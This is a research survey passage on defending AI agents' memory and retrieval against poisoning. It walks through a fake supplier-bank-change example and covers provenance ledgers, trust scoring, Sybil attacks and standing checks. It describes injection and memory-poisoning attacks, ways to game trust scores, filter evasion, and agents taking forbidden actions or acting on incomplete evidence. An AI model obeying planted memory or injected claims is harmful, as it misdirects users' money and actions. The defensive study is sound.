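A designer who tested only single summaries could settle on 0.5 and lose the label at the third.

When no parent exceeds the threshold, *MemLineage* treats the entry as trusted. This default is the weakest part of the design. In the paper's own tests, attacks succeeded when the agent left out the untrusted parent, when that parent's weight fell to 0.20 against a threshold of 0.3, or when the label weakened over five summaries. Operators can instead refuse sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but that blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which the user had saved an instruction directly.

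He and Yu's rule has no threshold, so a low score can't turn unverified material into a report. The rule still relies on the software to list every dependency, and neither design can recover a parent that nobody recorded.

### Using the label when the agent acts

In *MemLineage*, a program checks these labels separately for each detail of a sensitive action, such as sending money, before the action goes ahead. An untrusted email can be in the agent's context while the agent pays a bill, but it can't supply the recipient's account. In 13 scripted actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, this check blocked every value the attacker had supplied and still allowed nine actions, some after a correction. A cruder rule that refused to act whenever untrusted material was present allowed none.

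If the agent proposes an account from an untrusted source and a trusted source gives a different one, the program substitutes the trusted one and logs both sources. The rejected entry keeps its low trust level. For Harrow, the program would replace 9915 with 2207. This stops a thief from diverting the payment, but if Harrow really has changed banks, the money goes to its old account. *MemLineage* can also be set to ask the user, which seems better when a supplier's account number changes.

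*LEDGERMIND* also constrains an agent by provenance, but to improve reasoning over text and images rather than to protect a memory from attack. It reports gains in answer accuracy and in how faithfully the reasoning steps follow the evidence, while *MemLineage* mainly measures how often an attack leads to a forbidden action.

### Attack tests and running costs

The main test of *MemLineage* pits three levels of defence against three scripted attacks.

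| Defence | Planted entry without a valid key | Planted entry signed by the agent | Harmful text that the agent wrote in its own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Full *MemLineage* | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The results are the same on every run because no live model takes part. They show which mechanism stops which attack, but they don't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice.

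There is less evidence from live models. In one test, an agent summarised an untrusted document and recalled the summary in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials. With *MemLineage* it never did, although with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16%. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action, so its result isn't evidence that the defence works.

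The designers also used six banking attacks from AgentDojo, a public test of agents that meet hostile instructions in tool outputs, and set up the agent to trust those outputs. All six attacks succeeded with no defence and with signatures alone, and none succeeded with *MemLineage*. The agent completed only two of its six original tasks when the defence just refused the bad payment, and four when it substituted trusted values. However, the testers supplied the correct bill details as the trusted source, and a real company would need its own reliable source.

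The cryptography adds little time. Writing an entry took about 0.21 milliseconds, and retrieving and checking eight entries took 0.72, whereas a call to a large model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. These timings leave out the judge, which adds a model call to every write. Producing a proof from the Merkle tree took longer as the log grew, from 0.016 milliseconds for 16 entries to 0.30 for 256. In theory, the time should grow much more slowly than the log. If it kept growing at the measured rate, a proof from a million entries would take over a second.

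Khan and Kumar K S found that the ledger was one-fifth the size of the raw transcripts, partly because it leaves out the text. Their program checked about 126,000 events a second, or a million in about eight seconds.

### A ledger of what is still missing

The ledgers above record where each item came from. *Omni-Decision* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger that also records what the agent still needs to find out. The agent answers questions that require video, audio, web pages and calculation, and it starts a new ledger with four fields for each question.

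| Field | What it holds | In the Harrow case |
|---|---|---|
| Open needs | Evidence the agent still lacks | Confirmation of the new account by telephone |
| Facts | Values the answer requires | Amount filled in, account blank |
| Confirmed evidence | Findings with their source and time | The vendor record for 2207 |
| Conflicts | Contradictions nobody has resolved | 2207 against 9915 |

A model acting as a critic decides whether each tool output meets a need, and a separate program with fixed rules writes the entries. The ledger is ready when no essential need is open, every required fact has a value and no conflict remains. In one run, a film's end card gave only a month while a web source gave an exact date. The program kept both and blocked the answer until the agent resolved the mismatch.

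With the same models, tools and step limit, the agent answered 81.4% of 360 questions correctly using the ledger, 68.3% using a running summary and 60.3% using the raw history. This gain is much larger than Zhang and colleagues found when they put a ledger into a prompt. One likely reason is that here a program enforces the ledger and the critic filters out irrelevant material, so the gain can't be attributed to the layout alone. Even with the ledger, accuracy was only 14.7% when a weak model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, planned the steps.

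Ma and colleagues report that their agent costs about $1.20 per question, compared with $2.80 for Gemini 3.1 Pro answering directly with 79.4% accuracy. The agent got 67 questions wrong, about three quarters of them because a tool misread the media or a search didn't find the right material.

The readiness rule works only if the agent has found both sides of a disagreement. If the Harrow agent had listed only "find the supplier's account number" as a need and had read only the email and the website, it would have found an account number and two documents that agreed on it. The conflict field would be empty, and the readiness rule would allow payment to 9915.

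## Where a source's reliability figure comes from and how it changes

After recording Harrow's email, the agent's software has to rate how far the agent may rely on it. Most designs use a number between 0 and 1. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) separates three things that such a number can mix together. Trustworthiness is a real quality of the source, trust is one party's belief about how the source will act, and reputation is a community's shared view of the source. A ledger can record only trust and reputation, so its figure is an estimate of trustworthiness and may be wrong.

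Software can base the estimate on the channel, the source's track record or the wording of the input.

| Basis | What the software looks at | How a thief could get a high figure |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | The route by which the input arrived | Get the input onto a trusted route |
| Track record | How many earlier claims proved right | Send true claims first |
| Content | How confident the text sounds | Write confidently |

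### Trust set by channel

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests Aegis, a memory system built by Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis gives each item a trust level when it arrives. Text from the user counts as "internal" or higher, while tool outputs, web pages and messages from other agents count as "untrusted". A program can give what it writes a lower trust level than its own, but not a higher one. Aegis doesn't check whether an item is true, so an accurate web page gets the same level as a false one.

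The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a public benchmark whose answers lie in long chat histories. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer, such as that the user has 15 Spotify playlists when they have 20. These exchanges made up about 1.2% of the stored material, yet accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A filter that screens new entries for malicious content let all 360 exchanges through. It caught 83.2% of instructions hidden in tool outputs, but the false exchanges contained no instructions, and their text alone didn't show that the answers were wrong.

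That leaves the trust levels, which Aegis uses when it searches its memory. It ranks items by a weighted sum whose two main terms are:

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

Similarity measures how closely an item matches the question. Internal items have a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted items have 0. The table applies two pairs of weights to three Harrow items with invented similarities: the pair Aegis shipped with and a second pair Karunanidhi tried.

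| Item | Trust | Similarity | Score with wₛ = 0.60, wₜ = 0.15 (shipped) | Score with wₛ = 0.45, wₜ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow's email | 0 | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.405 |
| The buyer's vendor record | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.453 | 0.506 |
| An internal note on Harrow's delivery hours | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.425 |

With the shipped weights, the email ranks first because it resembles the question. An internal item can overcome a similarity gap of at most 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175, and the false exchanges in the test had an advantage of 0.32. With the second pair of weights, an internal item can overcome a gap of 0.544. The vendor record then ranks first, but even the note on delivery hours outranks the email, and would do so even if the email were honest.

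The shipped weights raised accuracy under attack only from 30.0% to 31.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The higher trust weight had large effects in both directions.

| What the memory contained | Accuracy without trust weighting | Accuracy with wₜ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| False exchanges; everything else trusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False exchanges, plus many harmless untrusted items | 31.7% | 70.0% |
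| No false exchanges, but the needed evidence was untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% overstates how well the method works. The harmless untrusted items never held an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions. In the last row, the ranking excluded every needed item for all 120 questions. The model's answer was some form of "I don't know" 96.2% of the time, so the weighting mostly replaced right answers with missing ones. If Harrow really changed banks and announced it by email, an agent with this memory might never retrieve the announcement.

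Karunanidhi concludes that no value of wₜ works in a sum like this one, because a weight large enough to beat an attacker who imitates the question also shuts out honest untrusted material. The proposed alternative is to reserve a limited share of the search results for untrusted items, but nobody has tested it yet. The attack was also simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a skilled attacker would probably do more damage.

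### Trust earned by track record

A channel figure treats a supplier of ten years like a stranger if both write by email. A track record can tell them apart. In Beta reputation, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, the ledger keeps two counts for each source, α for claims that proved right and β for claims that proved wrong. The reliability figure is the mean of a Beta distribution with those counts:

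reliability = α / (α + β)

If Harrow has 8 confirmed and 2 refuted claims, its figure is 8/10 = 0.80. Designers usually add a small starting value to each count, so that one claim can't produce a figure of 0 or 1. With 1 added to each count, Harrow's figure is 9/12 = 0.75.

The ledger should store the counts as well as the reliability figure. A source with 80 confirmed claims out of 100 has nearly the same mean as one with 8 out of 10, but its estimate is much more certain, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 compared with 0.12.

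The formula's weakness is that it counts every claim equally. Suppose Harrow's mailbox sends ten more claims that are true but trivial, such as delivery dates. Harrow then has 18 confirmed claims out of 20, and its figure rises to 0.90 (0.86 with the starting values). A patient thief with the stolen login could send accurate delivery dates for a month and then send account 9915. The agent would apply the higher figure to the account, even though the dates are no evidence about it. If the account claim is then refuted, the figure falls only to 18/21, or 0.86, which is still higher than the 0.80 Harrow had before the ten trivial claims.

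### Letting old evidence fade

Designers can limit the value of a long honest record by letting old evidence fade. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, analyse a ledger that does this for documents a model retrieves before answering. For each source, the ledger keeps a total a of evidence that its documents are poisoned, meaning planted to mislead, and a total b of evidence that they are sound. Each time someone judges a document from that source, the ledger updates both totals:

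1. a becomes 0.995a, plus 1 if the document was poisoned.
2. b becomes 0.98b, plus 1 if the document was sound.

The source's estimated share of poisoned documents is a/(a + b), so here a high number is bad.

Because b loses 2% at every step, it can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. A source gets 95% of the way there after about 150 sound documents, and further good behaviour adds almost nothing. Suppose the base rate, the share of an average source's documents assumed to be poisoned, is 34.3%. Without fading, a source with 1,000 sound documents could send about 520 detected fakes before its rating fell to average. With fading, this attack budget is 19, however long the source's good record. At a base rate of 5% it falls to 3, so Kumar and Sahaym always state the base rate alongside an attack budget. A budget this low also puts honest sources at risk, because an attacker who got three of a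 source's documents wrongly marked as poisoned could reduce its rating to average.

Bad evidence fades more slowly than good evidence in this ledger, which fits Wu and Konstantinidis's observation that a reputation usually grows slowly but can suffer quickly. If a fraction p of a source's documents are poisoned, the ledger's estimate of that fraction settles at 4p/(1 + 3p), which is higher than p. For a source with one poisoned document in ten, the estimate settles at 0.31, just below the expected 0.343, so the source still looks slightly better than average. It loses that advantage once p passes 11.5%. If both kinds of evidence faded at the same rate, that threshold would be 34.3%.

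This strictness harms honest sources, because a source that lies 11.5% of the time and an honest one whose documents reviewers wrongly condemn 11.5% of the time look the same in the ledger. With an expected share of 5%, a reviewer error rate of only 1.3% is enough for an honest source to lose its standing.

The design also limits how much a source's good record can lower the estimated chance that a suspicious document is poisoned. The odds of poisoning are multiplied by a factor based on the record, and that factor can't go below 0.25. If a content filter estimates an 80% chance of poisoning, the odds are 4 to 1, and even a perfect record reduces them to 1 to 1, or 50%.

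Kumar and Sahaym warn that all these figures come from formulas and simulation, and that none measures how well the ledger detects attacks. In their main experiments, a document's source always revealed whether the document was poisoned, so any score based on the source would have looked excellent. The budgets also cover only detected lies. The thief in the Harrow case needs only one lie, and the buyer may not detect it until the real Harrow asks for its money.

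### One serious lie among many true reports

Separate counts for separate subjects deal more directly with trivial true claims. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, apply the idea to connected vehicles, which share what their sensors detect. A hacked vehicle can hide one approaching car and report everything else correctly. If all its reports feed one score, the correct ones drown out the lie. Their method, SABER, works in four steps:

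1. It keeps a general trust score for each vehicle.
2. It looks for objects that a vehicle repeatedly leaves out or repeatedly reports without support.
3. It compares those reports with what the other vehicles have observed, leaving out the vehicle under examination.
4. It starts a separate Beta score for each suspicious pair of vehicle and object, and the lowest of these scores caps the vehicle's overall trust.

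In the third step, a contradiction counts for more when the other vehicles' evidence is clear. Its weight is proportional to |2q − 1|, where q is the probability the other vehicles assign to the object's existence. The weight is zero at q = 0.5, where they favor neither answer, and 80% of the maximum at q = 0.9.

The researchers compared SABER with MATE, an earlier method that pools evidence about all objects. They also removed parts of SABER to see which mattered. The results below are for simulated driving scenes in which the attacker lies about one object for ten frames.

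| Method | Hidden object: attackers flagged | Hidden object: honest vehicles flagged | Invented object: attackers flagged | Invented object: honest vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% | 100% | 5.6% |
| SABER with one pooled score in step 4 | 69.4% | 2.0% | 75.0% | 5.3% |
| SABER with the vehicle's own reports included in step 3 | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

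MATE catches slightly more vehicles that hide an object, but it wrongly flags four times as many honest ones and misses most invented objects. The two weakened versions of SABER use the full version's threshold, which exaggerates how much worse they perform. Both still flagged more honest vehicles than the full version when each version had its own threshold, chosen to catch at least 90% of attackers.

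The buyer can do the same for Harrow by keeping separate counts for delivery dates and bank details. Suppose the buyer has confirmed 18 of Harrow's delivery dates and refuted none, but has never checked an account number that came by email. Adding 1 to both the confirmed and refuted counts gives Harrow a figure of 19/20 = 0.95 for delivery dates and 1/2 = 0.50 for bank details. Confirming more delivery dates would not change the figure for bank details.

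The rest of SABER carries over less well. It relies on errors that persist, and Liu and colleagues say it may miss an attack that lasts only one or two frames. A fraudulent change of account can take a single message. SABER also needs other informed observers, and it can't settle a disagreement between two equally trusted observers.

### When sources and claims rate each other

A track record requires someone to confirm or refute a source's claims. TruthFinder, an algorithm that Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, is designed to work without such checks. It collects conflicting claims from many websites and estimates the reliability of the sites and the claims together. A site's rating is the average confidence of its claims, and a claim's confidence depends on the ratings of the sites that make it. The program starts by giving every site the same rating, then repeats the two calculations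 until the ratings barely change.

The simplest formula for a claim's confidence is 1 minus the product of (1 − rating) over all its sources. This is the probability that at least one source is right if they all err independently. Suppose a program treats the five Harrow inputs as separate sources, each with a starting rating of 0.5, and each makes only the claim about the account.

| Round | Rating of each input that gives 9915 | Rating of the vendor record, which gives 2207 |
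|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.99998 | 0.50 |

The four inputs agree, so confidence in 9915 rises to 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94. That figure becomes each input's rating, which raises the confidence further in the next round. Nothing outside the group ever confirms the number. A coordinated group could also raise its ratings by agreeing on many obscure facts that no other source mentions, then use those ratings to win a disputed claim.

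The full algorithm lets conflicting claims lower each other's confidence, which would make the result worse here because no other source supports the vendor record. It also damps all the scores because websites copy from each other, but it applies the same damping to copies and independent sources.

SABER's results indicate how much harm such a loop can do. When the reference included the examined vehicle's own reports, detection of hidden objects at the original threshold fell from 90.3% to 5.5%. Liu and colleagues also partly attribute MATE's poor results on invented objects to a loop in which the attacker's reports help to establish that the object exists. Leaving a source out of its own assessment stops a single liar from vouching for itself, but it wouldn't stop several liars from vouching for each other, and SABER assumes only one attacker.

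### Confidence read from the text

An agent that knows nothing else about a source can still estimate its reliability from how the source words a claim. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer. A model rates each statement's reliability from its wording, giving lower ratings for "maybe" and "I think" and higher ones for "confirmed" and "definitely."

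These ratings help only when sources conflict. In ordinary conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, where contradictions are rare, updating probabilities without such ratings was no more accurate than keeping the latest value. Singh then wrote 60 scenarios with conflicting statements. Where confident statements were usually true, the memory with ratings was always right, compared with 90% of the time for a model that read all the statements and 67% for keeping the latest value. In a further group of scenarios, where the false statements sounded confident and the true ones hesitant, the memory with ratings was always wrong.

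A thief would naturally create that last situation. False statements with words like "confirmed" and "verified" averaged a rating of 0.96, against 0.25 for hesitant ones. The result shows that whoever writes the text controls the rating. Singh wrote both the statements and the rating system, so it doesn't show that any particular commercial product would fail.

Filters that look for subtler signs can be just as fragile. PoisonedRAG, a widely used test attack, begins each planted passage with the question whose answer it is meant to corrupt. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt a published filter called RAGuard, and their version missed 19.1% of these passages. When they deleted the question and changed nothing else, it missed 76.3%. At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed used passages that contained the question, so those filters may have succeeded partly because the question was there.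 Twelve of the 21 did not report how often the filter, as deployed, rejected sound documents.

The paper's title refers to a different failure, which appeared when short planted passages were padded with shuffled words to the length of normal documents. The paper's own scoring model still ranked a poisoned document above a sound one about 95% of the time, but its scores had shifted, and at the threshold chosen beforehand it missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents. A rule such as "reject anything that scores above 0.5" can therefore stop working while the scores still contain useful information.

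### Capping confidence by channel

Singh's remedy is to combine the wording with the channel and use the lower figure:

r = min(channel trust, content confidence)

If the channel for Harrow's email has a trust of 0.4 and the email's confident wording scores 0.95, then r is 0.4, because the channel's trust caps r. Hesitant wording can still lower r, so a colleague's "I think it's 9915" on a channel rated 0.9 might get 0.25.

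In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false reports through a channel with a trust rating of 0.2. The capped memory kept the correct answer throughout, while memories that kept the latest value or relied on wording alone always switched to the false one. Majority counting stayed correct after three false reports but not after ten. The capped memory stayed correct after any number of false reports when the channel's trust rating was 0.5 or less, but it failed when the rating was above about 0.55.

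The arithmetic for two competing accounts suggests why the boundary lies there. Each report multiplies the odds on its account by r/(1 − r), where r is the source's reliability. This is the two-option version of the rule for hints in multiple-choice questions. For example, four trusted reports at 0.9 each would raise the odds on 2207 from even to about 6,600 to 1.

| r for each report of 9915 | Factor for one report | Factor for 50 reports | Result |
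|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | Nearly 0 | 2207 becomes even more likely |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | About 23,000 | 9915 wins |

A buyer could easily set the figure too high. Suppose it rates mail and web pages from known suppliers at 0.7 and its own telephone confirmation at 0.95. The four inputs that give 9915 multiply its odds by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30, while the telephone call multiplies the odds of 2207 by 19. The agent would favour 9915, even though the four inputs may all come from one thief.

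The cap also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel rated 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios. The first row of the table shows how this can happen. When there are two options, a report with r below 0.5 counts as evidence against the option it supports, even if the report is true.

An attacker can get around the cap by sending the false claim through a trusted tool. In the simulation, this attack succeeded every time when the tool's output got the tool's own high rating, but stopped succeeding when the claim kept the low rating of its original channel. *MemLineage* tries to enforce this with inherited trust levels. Singh describes the requirement but doesn't build a general system to meet it. The experiments also assume that the channel ratings are already set and correct, whereas a real buyer has to choose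 them.

### Grading everyone who handled a claim

A claim may pass through several tools and agents before one of them acts on it. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes a framework called ISNAD for such chains. It borrows from the Islamic study of hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad handed down by word of mouth. Scholars recorded each report's chain of narrators (the isnad), graded each narrator's honesty and precision (rijal), and judged the content separately from the chain.

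ISNAD gives each tool or agent a grade for each subject area, and a chain takes the grade of its lowest-graded member. Suppose Harrow's email has a grade of 0.4, a tool that extracts text from it has 0.95 and an agent that summarises the text has 0.9. The chain's grade is 0.4, while an average would be 0.75 and would hide the email's low grade. However, the minimum does not depend on the chain's length. If each of ten handlers is right 90% of the time and they err independently, a claim survives all ten intact only about 35% of the time, but the chain's grade is still 0.9. ISNAD combines the chain's grade with a separate check of the content, then uses the claim, sends it for review or quarantines it.

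In a test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, the framework quarantined every claim whose chain contained a rejected narrator and could trace each quarantine to the grade that caused it. The rule requires those quarantines, so the test mainly shows that the software applies the rule. ISNAD partly failed at the harder task of identifying which narrators should get bad grades. Its process for recovering the grades missed the narrator with the most faults. According to a reader's comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, that narrator's fault rate was 18%.

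*Grading the Narrators* also reports two analyses as inconclusive. One was meant to compare ISNAD with an alternative when both accepted the same share of claims, but ISNAD couldn't accept enough claims with the content checker it used. According to the same reader, the checker returned "unverifiable" for most real prose.

The missed narrator matters more than the inconclusive comparison, because weakest-link grading protects an agent only from handlers that already have poor grades. If Harrow earned a good grade before someone stole its login, it keeps that grade until a person discovers the theft and lowers it. Until then, a chain with the fraudulent email, a reliable extraction tool and a careful summary still gets a good grade.

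## Binding each claim to its speaker and its subject

A reliability grade for Harrow is useful only if the agent knows which claims Harrow made. The agent also has to know what each claim is about, because a true statement about one account is no evidence about another. Identity binding therefore combines a speaker binding, which ties a claim to the party that made it, with a subject binding, which ties the claim to the person, account, transaction or moment it concerns. An error in either can lead the agent to make the wrong decision about the Harrow payment.

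| Wrong binding | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A thief writes the email and the agent credits it to Harrow | The thief gets the money |
| Subject (party) | An unrelated firm, Harrow Logistics, announces its new account and the agent files it under Harrow | The wrong company gets the money |
| Subject (transaction) | The agent uses the approval of one invoice to pay another for the same amount | The buyer pays an invoice nobody approved |
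| Subject (time) | The agent relies on a telephone call from before Harrow changed banks | The money goes to a closed account |

Only the first error involves a lie. In the other three, every input can be true of something, but the agent applies it to the wrong thing.

### Cheap identities and the Sybil attack

The display name on an email is weak evidence of who sent it, because the sender chooses it. An authenticated origin identifier is a name that comes with proof a program can check. A mail domain can serve as one, and so can a public key, because only the holder of the matching private key can make signatures that the public key verifies. Both identify whoever controls the domain or the private key, who in Harrow's case may be a thief.

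An authenticated identifier also does not show that two names belong to two parties. In a Sybil attack, which John Douceur described in 2002, one party poses as many. Suppose the agent asks an open network of traders which account Harrow uses and accepts the majority answer. Three honest traders answer 2207. A thief creates four keys and uses them to send four validly signed messages for 9915, so the agent accepts 9915 by four votes to three.

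The thief needs n + 1 identities to outvote n honest voters. If each costs c, the attack costs (n + 1)c. A new key costs almost nothing, so even a thousand honest voters would barely raise the price. With three honest voters, each identity would have to cost more than €10,000 to make the attack unprofitable on a €40,000 invoice, and that price would keep out honest traders too. Douceur argued that without a central authority to certify identities, a system can't rule out the attack under realistic conditions. Counting votes therefore makes sense only among parties that somebody has checked and enrolled.

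### Checking identity and delegation offline

In *Vouchsafe* (2025), Kuri describes a system that checks who made a statement, and on whose authority, without a network connection. Its intended settings include disaster zones and censored or deliberately disrupted networks.

A Vouchsafe identity is a readable label followed by a hash of the owner's public key, for example "harrow.k7q2" (shortened here). Every signed statement includes the signer's identity and full public key. A program checks the signature against the key, then hashes the key and compares the result with the hash in the identity, so it doesn't need a directory of key owners. The system has four kinds of statement.

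| Statement | What it does | Harrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | States a fact | A clerk signs "Our account is 9915" |
| Vouch | Endorses one earlier statement for listed purposes | The finance director endorses the clerk's statement |
| Revocation | Withdraws one of the issuer's own earlier statements | The director withdraws the endorsement |
| Burn | Ends the issuer's identity and cancels its other statements | The director's key is stolen, so the director burns the identity |

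A vouch includes a hash of the exact statement it endorses, so nobody can later substitute a different account number. To evaluate a statement, the buyer's program first discards everything that the issuers have revoked or burned. It then looks for a chain of vouches that starts with a party the buyer already trusts and ends at the statement. The chain carries only the authority that all its parts have in common:

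scope of chain = root scope ∩ scope of every vouch ∩ scope of the statement

The root scope is what the buyer trusts the first party to say. Suppose the buyer trusts Harrow's finance director on delivery dates and bank details, but the director vouches for the clerk's statement only for delivery dates. The intersection is "delivery dates", so the program doesn't accept the statement as authority for new bank details. The program can't combine scopes from separate chains. A thousand vouches from strangers add nothing, because none of their chains starts with a trusted party. Vouchsafe resists a Sybil attack here because it looks for one valid chain and never counts endorsements.

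Vouchsafe identities are still easy to create. One key can carry any number of labels, and each combination of key and label is a separate identity in the model, so a program that counted identities could count one person many times. A burn also applies to only one identity, so under the paper's definitions, other identities that use the same stolen key stay valid until someone burns them too.

A program working offline cannot tell that a key has been stolen until it receives the burn. Kuri notes that an attacker who blocks or delays burns and revocations can prolong the use of old authority. Expiry dates limit the damage if the program has a reliable clock.

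### The right tool and the wrong target

An agent can misidentify the subject even when nobody is attacking it. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, measured how often this happens in 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the directory lists more than one Alex. They ran five models with six methods for choosing and checking actions, for a total of 1,800 runs.

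The models never chose the wrong tool, but with the four methods that required them to act, they used the right tool on the wrong person, document or record in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs. First retrieving a list of possible targets made no difference.

The other two methods check the target before the agent acts. Each tool has a list of things the agent must identify, which for a payment might be the supplier, the invoice and the account. The agent scores the candidates for each item from 0 to 1 and goes ahead only if both of these conditions hold:

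- best score > τ
- best score − second-best score > δ

Suppose τ = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, and that Harrow scores 0.90 and Harrow Logistics scores 0.82. Harrow's score is above τ, but its lead of 0.08 is below δ, so the agent asks which company the user means. The experiment prompted the models to compare candidates this way and did not use a separately calibrated scoring model. The stricter of the two methods also required the agent to record its evidence for each choice.

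| Method | Task completed correctly | Completed, or rightly left for the user to clarify | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Retrieve candidates, then act | 74.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Check score and margin | 31.7% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Check target and record evidence | 26.0% | 34.3% | 0% |

Both checks eliminated wrong targets, but they also stopped much legitimate work. With the score-and-margin check, the agent held back in the remaining 60% of runs, even though the task had a findable answer. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary clarification, but that measure covers only tasks with a single plausible target. If a company used this check for payments, its staff might have to answer questions about most of them.

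The comparison also makes direct action look worse than it should. Some tasks had no single right target, and the direct methods weren't allowed to ask, so any action counted as an error. Those tasks account for about 8 of the 26 percentage points. The other errors were concentrated in a few kinds of task. Acting directly always failed when the agent had to pick the right calendar event, failed 20% of the time when names collided, and never failed on similar customer accounts. None of the tasks was a payment, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would confuse Harrow with Harrow Logistics.

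### Evidence about a different charge

An agent may act on the right target but rely on evidence about something else. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of charge C2, a suspected duplicate. The agent looks up charge C1, sees $49.99 and refunds $49.99 on C2. The refund may be correct, but the agent checked only C1, so it never established that C2 was a duplicate, that it qualified for a refund or even that it was for $49.99.

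*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into a benchmark of 656 cases. Its Evidence Ledger links every fact to the tool call that produced it and to the thing the fact describes. After the run, a program with fixed rules checks whether the agent had each required fact, about the right thing, before it acted. The rule also covers later steps. For example, if the agent must send the customer a refund number, it has to be the number that this refund returned. The ledger is used only to grade agents, so it wouldn't stop a bad refund in progress.

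The researchers tested ten combinations of model and agent software, with models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measure | Range across the ten combinations |
|---|---|
| Correctly judges whether a described action should go ahead | 77.9–97.7% |
| Gathers the evidence and completes a single action correctly | 31.3–61.1% |
| Acts before the evidence is complete, among runs with an action | 37.0–66.9% |
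| Acts correctly, among runs where it acts after the evidence is complete | 83.3–100% |

Agents that could recognise a justified action often failed to gather the justification themselves. Once they had it, they usually carried out a single action correctly. The third row covers every kind of missing evidence, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents confuse two charges.

In a further experiment, the researchers hid one decisive record in each of 43 cases, and each of three agents still acted in roughly half of them. When the person making the request told the agents that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory, the number of cases in which they acted fell from 23, 20 and 23 to 6, 10 and 6. The experiment measured only what the agents did, so it doesn't show why the assurance made them more cautious. A buyer can't assume that an agent would react the same way to an email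 that says "our new bank details have already been verified".

Payment software could apply the benchmark's rule before paying an invoice. It would reject an approval that listed a different invoice number, even if the supplier and amount matched.

### Crediting a claim to the right source

An agent can also mix up sources when it reports what it found. Suppose it writes to a manager, "According to our vendor record, Harrow's account is 9915." The number is in the email, so a checker that pools all the documents would find support for it and pass the sentence. The manager would then wrongly believe that the buyer had confirmed 9915 by telephone.

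Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *ProvenanceGuard*, present a checker for this error and test it on medical agents, which combine patients' records with published research. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the agent's answer into separate claims.
2. It finds the source whose text is most similar to each claim.
3. It estimates whether that source supports the claim.
4. It compares that source with the one the answer credits.

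If any claim fails, the checker blocks the whole answer and tries to repair it. In a test on 361 claims from 40 agent runs, it blocked 99.3% of the claims it should have, but about a third of the claims it blocked were sound. It identified the right source for 85.8% of the 260 claims that had one.

The checker performed much worse when several sources covered the same topic. On a harder set of questions, it found the right source for 50.3% of claims, and for 39.2% where the misleading alternative was another patient's record or the wrong chart. It got both the source and its relation to the claim right only 12.7% of the time.

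The checker did catch all 50 false attributions that the researchers planted. Those were easier to catch because each credited a fact from a patient's record to the research literature or the reverse. The fourth step compares kinds of source, and two patients' charts are the same kind, so that comparison can't tell them apart. The Harrow agent has the harder problem because notices from Harrow and Harrow Logistics would look much alike. Where suppliers have unique reference numbers, matching the number exactly is probably safer than judging similar text.

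Repairs often left little of the original answer. The checker blocked 173 answers in the full set of 281 runs. All of them eventually passed, but in 144 cases the system fell back on a conservative replacement instead of substantially rewriting the answer.

### Who may say what about whom

A claim can have a genuine speaker and a clear subject and still come from someone with no right to make it. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies this problem in catalogues of software packages. A coding agent has to choose between two packages, and the publisher of one has falsely written in that package's description that development of the other has stopped. The statement contains no instruction to the agent, and the publisher is using its own account. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the dishonest publisher's package in 90 of 90 trials with the statement and in none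 without it.

Adding a valid signature hardly helped, as the attack still worked in 69 of 72 cases. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, though the signature proved only who had published the package.

The proposed remedy is a check on standing, meaning a speaker's right to make a given kind of claim about a given subject. A model first reduces each claim to a speaker s, a subject u, a property p and a value v. A fixed rule then admits the claim if

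s = u, or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p)

AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties that the platform allows to make claims about property p for any subject. A publisher may therefore describe its own package, and the platform may state that any package is out of date. The rule does not depend on the value v, so the program never has to decide whether the claim is true. If the rule rejects a claim, the system deletes the sentence containing it and the agent chooses again.

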